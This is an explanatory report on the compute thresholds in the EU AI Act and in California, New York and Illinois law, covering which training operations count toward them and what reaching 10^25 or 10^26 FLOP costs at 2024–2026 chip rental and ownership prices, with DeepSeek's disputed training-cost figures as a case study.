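# The cost of reaching regulatory training-compute thresholds as compute prices change

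## What do the compute thresholds say, and which operations count?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, the additions and multiplications used to train an AI model, above which a law places extra duties on the model or its developer. These duties include notifying a regulator or publishing a safety report. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Developers have to buy or rent the computers that do this arithmetic, so the cost of reaching a fixed threshold changes with chips, rental markets and training methods.

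### Operations, speeds and powers of ten

An AI model covered by these laws consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A *training run* sets the parameters. The computer takes a piece of data, usually text split into word fragments called tokens, calculates the model's prediction of what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The long first run on broad data is *pretraining*. Developers then continue with *fine-tuning* on smaller, chosen data sets and with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

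A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary arithmetic step, and the thresholds count the total FLOP used in training. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. People often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the unit of the training thresholds as operations "per second".

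*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using the Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 chips for a week or 10,000 for a year. The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU threshold of 10^25, so a developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP has doubled the EU figure but reached only a fifth of the US one.

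Chips do not hold their peak speed through a real run, since they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share they achieve is the *utilisation*. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, builds it into the first of two estimation methods in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

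The other method starts from the model's design and ignores the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rule of thumb. For each token, computing the prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes roughly four. The formula holds for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

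### The thresholds in force and withdrawn

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in late 2026 | What crossing brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | A presumption of "systemic risk", which the provider can contest; notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
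| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Largely the same, plus yearly independent audits for the largest developers |
| US Treasury rule on outbound investment | More than 10^25 (10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | In effect since 2 January 2025 | A ban on certain US investments in Chinese AI; above 10^23, a duty to notify the Treasury |
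| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequences) | Withdrawn January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests |
| US AI Diffusion rule | More than 10^26 | Withdrawn 2025 | Export controls on the parameters of closed models |

The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models (models able to do a wide range of tasks competently) that pose "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The two-week period can start before training ends, because the duty also covers a provider who learns that its model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects providers to estimate the total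 before the large pretraining run begins.

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and weighs benchmark scores as well as how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards, planned or already in place, as a reason to take a model out of the class. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so a provider with a model just above 10^25 has a stronger case each year that the leading models pull ahead. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

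California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The definition does not consider how dangerous a model is, so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless. The statute also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

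Developers above the threshold have modest everyday duties. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

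New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The first version combined 10^26 FLOP with a minimum spend on training, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the substantive duties begin only in 2028. Of the three states, only Illinois requires the largest developers to hire independent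 auditors every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based. In effect, this covers every major developer in the world.

The US federal government currently has no binding general compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of training above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Trump administration rescinded the order (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*). A few months later, the administration also rescinded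 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule, an export-control measure from the last days of the Biden administration. The voluntary scheme for testing frontier models that followed, set out in a June 2026 executive order, contains no compute figure. Crowell & Moring report that it leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

The 10^26 figure remains in use, though the order that introduced it is no longer in force. CSIS traces the high American thresholds to Executive Order 14110, and the figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft's definition of a frontier model as largely the same as the states'. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, so if Congress enacted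 it, the state thresholds could lapse while federal law used the same figure. The draft's prospects were uncertain when the Forum wrote.

### Which operations go into the total

Developers perform many kinds of computation to make a model, so whether it was "trained with 10^25 FLOP" depends on which of them count as training. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. California's definition is shorter and names fewer activities.

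| Activity | EU, towards 10^25 | California SB 53, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples later thrown away | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new one reuses | Counts | Counts as the "original training run" |
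| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The EU column depends on whether the computation contributes to the model itself or only to what the engineers know. If a laboratory's experiment with a new training recipe fails, and it then builds the real model with a better recipe, the European Commission leaves out the experiment's compute. The experiment may have been indispensable, but it helped "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written for training. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the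 best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it could not have picked the 10 without making the rest.

That example matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which are then used in training according to their scores. The Commission's list does not mention these attempts, but it would be odd to count discarded synthetic samples and leave out low-scoring attempts, and the general rule on capabilities suggests counting both. However, the Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

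Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the parent. Training the parent may have taken a hundred times as much compute as training the child. Of the parent's compute, only the part used to generate those outputs counts toward the child's total, and only if the resulting data is not public. A developer with a large parent model can therefore train a capable child that stays well under a threshold. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from other covered models, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note, but California's definition, which New York then adopted, does not mention distillation.

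The total can also grow after release. The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pretraining run and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A company that pretrains with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning has crossed the 10^25 threshold and must notify the Commission. This is why the Commission tells providers whose estimates fall short of the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use. New York has a similar rule, under which the total includes the original training run and later work on the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

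Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. They said that the regularities linking compute to performance describe pretraining, so a threshold on the combined total has no empirical basis. They added that re-measuring the total after every round of fine-tuning would be a burden, and that the extra compute was too small to matter. It was usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. This third argument describes the models of its time and weakens as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. If a developer spends as much compute on it as on pretraining, a pretraining-only rule misses half the total. The first argument still partly holds. The laws add pretraining and reinforcement-learning FLOPs as if they contributed equally to capability, and nobody has shown that they do.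 Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, with a small fraction of the operations.

#### Modifying somebody else's model

Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This keeps a small firm that fine-tunes a large open model from facing the same duties as the laboratory that built it. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

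The rule is relative because bigger models take more operations to process the same amount of new training data, so a fixed allowance would favour people who modify small models. When a company's modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the one-third mark, the result is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if the company itself used far fewer than 10^25 operations. A developer can therefore enter the EU's strictest class with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission thinks few modifications are that large at present and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

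California's text is less clear on this. It counts the original run together with later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which is clear when one company does both but less so when a start-up retrains a model that someone else pretrained. The definition of a frontier developer suggests that the start-up is not covered, since it refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but that does not settle whether a company that retrains the parameters is one.

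#### The lower EU figure, and how exact the count must be

The EU also has a lower threshold than its main one of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, and its provider as subject to basic duties on documentation and copyright, if training used more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is based on the compute that developers typically use to train models with about a billion parameters; the Commission's eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model above it may not be general-purpose and a model below it may be. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. For the lower threshold, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which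 is narrower than the cumulative total used for the 10^25 threshold.

Providers may estimate compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler did not think such details critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and a 30% error amounts to a little over two months of that growth.

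The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Chips perform low-precision operations faster, so a developer who trains at low precision gets more countable operations from each GPU-hour and reaches a threshold for less money.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Regulators could have chosen a measure closer to what worries them, such as results on dangerous-capability tests or the number of users. Heim and Koessler list timing among the features that make compute usable in law. A capability test needs a finished model and a user count needs a released one, but a developer can work out its training compute before the run starts, and usually has to, because it must reserve chips and budget for them. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, when a thief could already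 steal the parameters.

Compute is also easy to measure and hard to fake. It is a single number that can be calculated from chip records or the formula 6 × P × D, whereas a benchmark score depends on the choice of test and becomes outdated as models improve. The Commission gives a similar reason for using compute, which is that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. A developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little else, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. When California's legislature told its Department of Technology how to review the definitions in SB 53, it similarly asked for ones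 that are simple, can be applied early and can be verified by outsiders.

Compute thresholds assume that training compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler call that relationship the most important feature on their list, and perhaps the most controversial. It depends on *scaling laws*, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these connections is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want to use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that compute will work even as a first filter for much longer. Better data, distillation and more efficient designs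 let developers reach similar capability with fewer operations, and the two lawyers expect these methods to make the existing thresholds obsolete.

The remaining feature on Heim and Koessler's list is cost. A run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as a run of 10^25 on the same hardware, so a high enough threshold should cover only organisations with a great deal of money and exclude start-ups and university groups. California's legislature had the same aim, and in the findings at the head of SB 53 it wrote of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies". Unlike the other features, cost depends on a market price. In ten years, a run of 10^26 operations will involve the same amount of arithmetic, and a developer will still be able to count it in advance, whatever it costs by then. But as Heim and Koessler recognised, when the cost of compute falls, more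 developers can cross a fixed threshold, and duties written for the richest companies begin to apply to smaller ones.

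## How much does a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP cost?

At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on rented Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Rental prices were higher in late 2026, which raises the costs to about $19 million and $190 million. These figures cover only the rental cost of one successful run, not experiments, failed attempts or salaries.

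### From operations to dollars

In the Commission's hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U, the product N × L is the chip time that the developer pays for. Solving for it, and dividing by 3,600 to turn seconds into hours, gives:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (H × U × 3,600)

Cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100's peak speed, H, as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but notes that this assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, and that the speed is half as high without it. Ordinary training runs do not use sparsity, so the relevant speed is about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which the Commission also uses. Putting the advertised speed into the formula would give half the true cost.

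At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 per hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million GPU-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes about 70 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, these runs cost about $14 million and $140 million.

A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time takes about 3,250 H100s, and reaching 10^26 takes about 32,500. The formula gives the same cost for a slower run on fewer chips, such as a year-long run on about 800 H100s to reach 10^25.

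The number of chips a run needs affects whether a developer can rent them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that cloud companies would rent a customer hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months at short notice, for up to about $30 million. Above that, laboratories tended to buy their own chips, which took about half a year. By those estimates, a run of 10^25 FLOP is near the upper end of what a newcomer could rent quickly, and a run of 10^26 is several times too large.

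### Utilisation and number format

The 40% is an assumption, and other sources assume 30% to 50%. Epoch AI uses 30% in an example in which 1,000 H100s reach about 10^24 FLOP in two months. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the growth of training compute, assumes 40% for the largest runs of 2024, and the Commission's own H100 example assumes 50%. Cost is inversely proportional to this percentage, so a developer that achieves 50% pays 40% less than one that achieves 30%.

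The number format matters more, because the H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the thresholds count both equally. The costs below are for reaching each threshold on H100s at $2 an hour.

| Utilisation | 10^25 in 16-bit | 10^26 in 16-bit | 10^25 in 8-bit | 10^26 in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18.7M | $187M | $9.4M | $94M |
| 40% | $14.0M | $140M | $7.0M | $70M |
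| 50% | $11.2M | $112M | $5.6M | $56M |

The costs in the 8-bit columns are lower limits, because they apply only if the whole run uses 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. A developer that keeps some of the arithmetic in 16 bits for accuracy saves less.

### Which hourly price?

The price of an H100-hour varies more than either of those inputs. The cheapest sellers are mostly *neoclouds*, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised on-demand rate, for customers who make no long commitment, at $3.53. The outlet warns against comparing the two figures directly because they rest on different data.

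The large general cloud companies charge much more. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists an on-demand server with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and $88.49 from Google Cloud, or $6.88 and $11.06 per chip-hour. AWS also sells prepaid blocks of time at $5.97 per chip-hour, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026).

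Few developers would pay those list prices for a large run. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers rent most chips under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. On-demand capacity is often what a provider has left over, and its posted price seldom changes. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026.

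| Price basis for the H100 | Per GPU-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $16M | $165M |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $19M | $192M |
| Median advertised on-demand rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $25M | $248M |
| AWS prepaid block, October 2026 | $5.97 | $42M | $419M |
| AWS on-demand, September 2026 | $6.88 | $48M | $483M |
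| Google Cloud on-demand, September 2026 | $11.06 | $78M | $777M |

(All rows assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.)

The first two rows are the better guide to what a run costs. At 30% to 50% utilisation, they give about $13 million to $26 million for 10^25 FLOP, and ten times that for 10^26. The lower rows are partly hypothetical, because thousands of chips may not be available at the posted prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely.

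A customer who rents at a contract price pays for the whole term, which the table does not show. Renting 3,250 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $67 million. A 90-day run takes up a quarter of the year, so the $16 million in the table is the true cost only if the developer has other work for the chips during the remaining nine months. A large laboratory does, since it also runs experiments and serves customers, but a start-up that wants to train one model may not.

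A longer lease does not necessarily bring a much lower rate. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a Chinese provider offered H100s in October 2026 on a five-year lease at about 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or roughly $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. That was only 3.4% below a one-year quote from the same month. The lease fixes the rate until it ends, but renewal can be expensive. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

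### A newer chip, the B200

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *Slowdown After 2028* gives the Blackwell chip a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times that of the H100. At 40% utilisation it performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours and 10^26 takes 28 million. A 90-day run needs about 1,300 chips to reach the EU threshold and 12,900 to reach the American one.

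At late-2026 rental prices, a run costs more on the B200 than on the older H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. At that price, 10^25 FLOP costs $26 million and 10^26 costs $264 million, compared with $19 million and $192 million on H100s at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The B200 would be cheaper only if it rented for less than about $6.90 an hour.

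This comparison is rough. The B200 price is an "implied" one, which may not match what large customers pay under contract, and the H100 price is six weeks older. The speed is for the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If a B200 in another type of server ran 10% slower, it would cost 11% more per operation. But even at the advertised price of $3.53, the H100 is slightly cheaper per operation. SemiAnalysis also found that H100s can offer the best value for training, while the newest systems are better suited to running large finished models for users. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that B200 rents rose 120% between January and October 2026, while H100 rents rose only 35%. Demand for running finished models may help explain the difference.

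### Why published estimates differ

Heim and Koessler put the cost at $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26 in 2024, half the figures for H100s rented at $2 an hour. Their estimate also covers only the compute for the final large run. They assumed a rent of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they called "rather optimistic", but the lower price accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The rest comes from their assumption that each chip would do more computation per hour.

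They do not state a utilisation next to their price, but it can be calculated. At $1.80 an hour, $7 million buys about 3.9 million GPU-hours, so each chip would have to average 0.71 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 72% of the H100's 16-bit peak, well above the 30% to 50% that others assume, or 36% of its 8-bit peak, which is within that range. Their estimate is therefore reasonable for a developer that trains in 8-bit and finds a low price, but too low for one that trains in 16-bit. At October 2026 prices, even the 8-bit run would cost about $10 million, or $11 million at 36% utilisation.

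Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training actual models in two ways. One multiplies chip-hours by a cloud rental price, as the formula above does. Their preferred method estimates the cost to a developer that owns its chips, by adding the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate newer chips improve on it, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The cloud method gave results about twice as high on average. They expected it to overstate costs because large developers mostly own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

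Their best-known result is $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Slowdown After 2028* puts that run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cost was $20 million per 10^25 FLOP. This is higher than the $14 million on rented H100s, even though it is an owner's cost, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, which have less than a third of the H100's peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 45 million A100-hours, at an average of $0.90 each.

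The same method gives a lower cost for newer hardware. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a large H100 cluster costs about $45,000 per chip, including servers, networking and buildings. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, a new H100 loses about $1.66 of value per hour, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs the cluster's owner about $12 million before electricity. If the chips are a year old when the run starts, this cost is about $8 million.

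The essay estimates that a Blackwell chip costs about $55,000, which works out to roughly $2 an hour and under $6 million for 10^25 FLOP. An owner therefore pays about half as much per operation on Blackwell chips as on new H100s, while someone renting in late 2026 pays more. These prices predate a rise in server prices in early 2026, so a company that bought Blackwell chips later would have saved less.

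Cottier and colleagues also projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That projection follows the largest run of each year, and these runs use more compute each year, so it does not estimate the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

For a developer that owns its hardware, a single run costs much less than the hardware did. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the $40 million they charge to the run. At the prices in *Slowdown After 2028*, the 3,250 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $146 million to buy and install, and the 32,500 for 10^26 would cost about $1.5 billion. With Blackwell chips, the totals are about $71 million and $710 million. A developer that cannot find enough chips to rent has to raise the full amount before training starts,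 and can recover the part not charged to the run only by using the chips for other work or selling them.

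## What belongs in the cost of a training run?

Cost figures for the same training run can differ by a factor of almost 300. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its language model V3 at $5.576 million, and critics answered with figures of $500 million, $1 billion and $1.6 billion. Most of these figures can be true at once because they cover different things, but only DeepSeek's is much use for estimating the cost of reaching a compute threshold.

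### DeepSeek's calculation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the training cost by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. It computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 96%. Extending the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the end took only 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished pretraining in under two months, without having to return to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that had to repeat part of the run would pay more than $5.576 million for the same model.

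The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek used its own cluster. The company also wrote that its $5.576 million total covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

### How readers took the figure

The software developer Simon Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. He noted that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek, to train its open model Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text. That comparison is fair because it compares one training run with another. The technology newsletter Stratechery said the cost seemed impossibly low, but repeated DeepSeek's warning that it covered only the final run.

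Many readers missed the warning in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that adds reinforcement learning to V3 to improve its reasoning. TechSpot attributed V3's $5.576 million figure to R1 and reported that DeepSeek's claim had caused a record one-day loss of $600 billion in Nvidia's market value. It then gave $1.6 billion as the "true" cost, but that figure is an estimate of the purchase price of all of DeepSeek's servers.

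According to Fortune (2025), several experts considered DeepSeek's claims misleading or untrue. One of them, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Even if he was right, the technical report could still be accurate, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them.

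The most detailed reply came from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate, and they were confident that the GPUs alone had cost more than $500 million. They called the $6 million headline wrong, comparing it to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. These are outsiders' estimates of a private company's assets, but the criticism of the headline does not depend on exact figures.

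In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, accepted the $5.576 million figure for V3 at face value but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, whereas the comparison with total spending would make it look several hundred times cheaper.

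He also argued that a gap of this size was normal. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the American models by a factor of two, so a cost eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend. He made both guesses while defending export controls on his competitor's chips, but his comparison of one run with another is sound even if they are wrong.

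### Four costs and the questions they answer

| Cost | What it covers | Figure for DeepSeek | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost at rental prices | The GPU-hours of the run that produced the released model, times a rent | $5.576M for V3, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | What does a given number of FLOP cost? |
| Amortised cost | The part of the chips' purchase price that the run used up, plus electricity | About $3.3M to $4.6M for V3 before electricity (see below) | What does the run cost a developer that owns its chips? |
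| All research compute | Experiments, synthetic data, abandoned models and final runs | DeepSeek excluded it from its V3 figure | Who can develop such a model from scratch? |
| Purchase price of the cluster | All chips and servers, whatever the company uses them for | About $1.6B, according to Patel and colleagues; about $1B for the chips, according to Amodei | How much capital does the company have in hardware? |

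The amortised figure comes from applying the method of Cottier and colleagues to V3. With an installed price of $45,000 per chip, as in *Slowdown After 2028*, a new H100 loses about $1.66 of value an hour and a year-old one about $1.20. Amodei thought that DeepSeek's H800s had probably reached China before the United States banned their export in October 2023, which would make them at least a year old when V3's training began. At $1.20 an hour, V3's GPU-hours cost $3.3 million. At the new-chip rate, they would have cost $4.6 million. These figures are rough, because an H800 may not have cost the same as an H100, but they suggest that DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour was not too low for a company using its own hardware.

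The chips that trained V3 would have cost about $92 million to buy and install at the same price, and they made up about 4% of the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis counted. DeepSeek would have owned the other 48,000 whether or not it had trained V3. The $1.6 billion therefore indicates DeepSeek's size, and dividing it by the number of released models would not give the cost of any of them.

For a compute threshold, the final run matters most, together with the synthetic data and later training that the EU rules add to it. A developer can cross 10^25 FLOP with a bad recipe and no experiments, because the operations count even if the model performs poorly.

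### R1 and the $294,000

DeepSeek published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplementary material to a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the same form as the one for V3:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
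| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total excludes the cost of V3, the base model for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of roughly $6 million for V3. The two runs together cost $5.87 million. The table also omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on A100 chips with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

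The smaller figure also caused confusion. *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025), a press summary, linked the sum to 512 chips running for 80 hours. That run used about 41,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so it matches only the last stage in the table.

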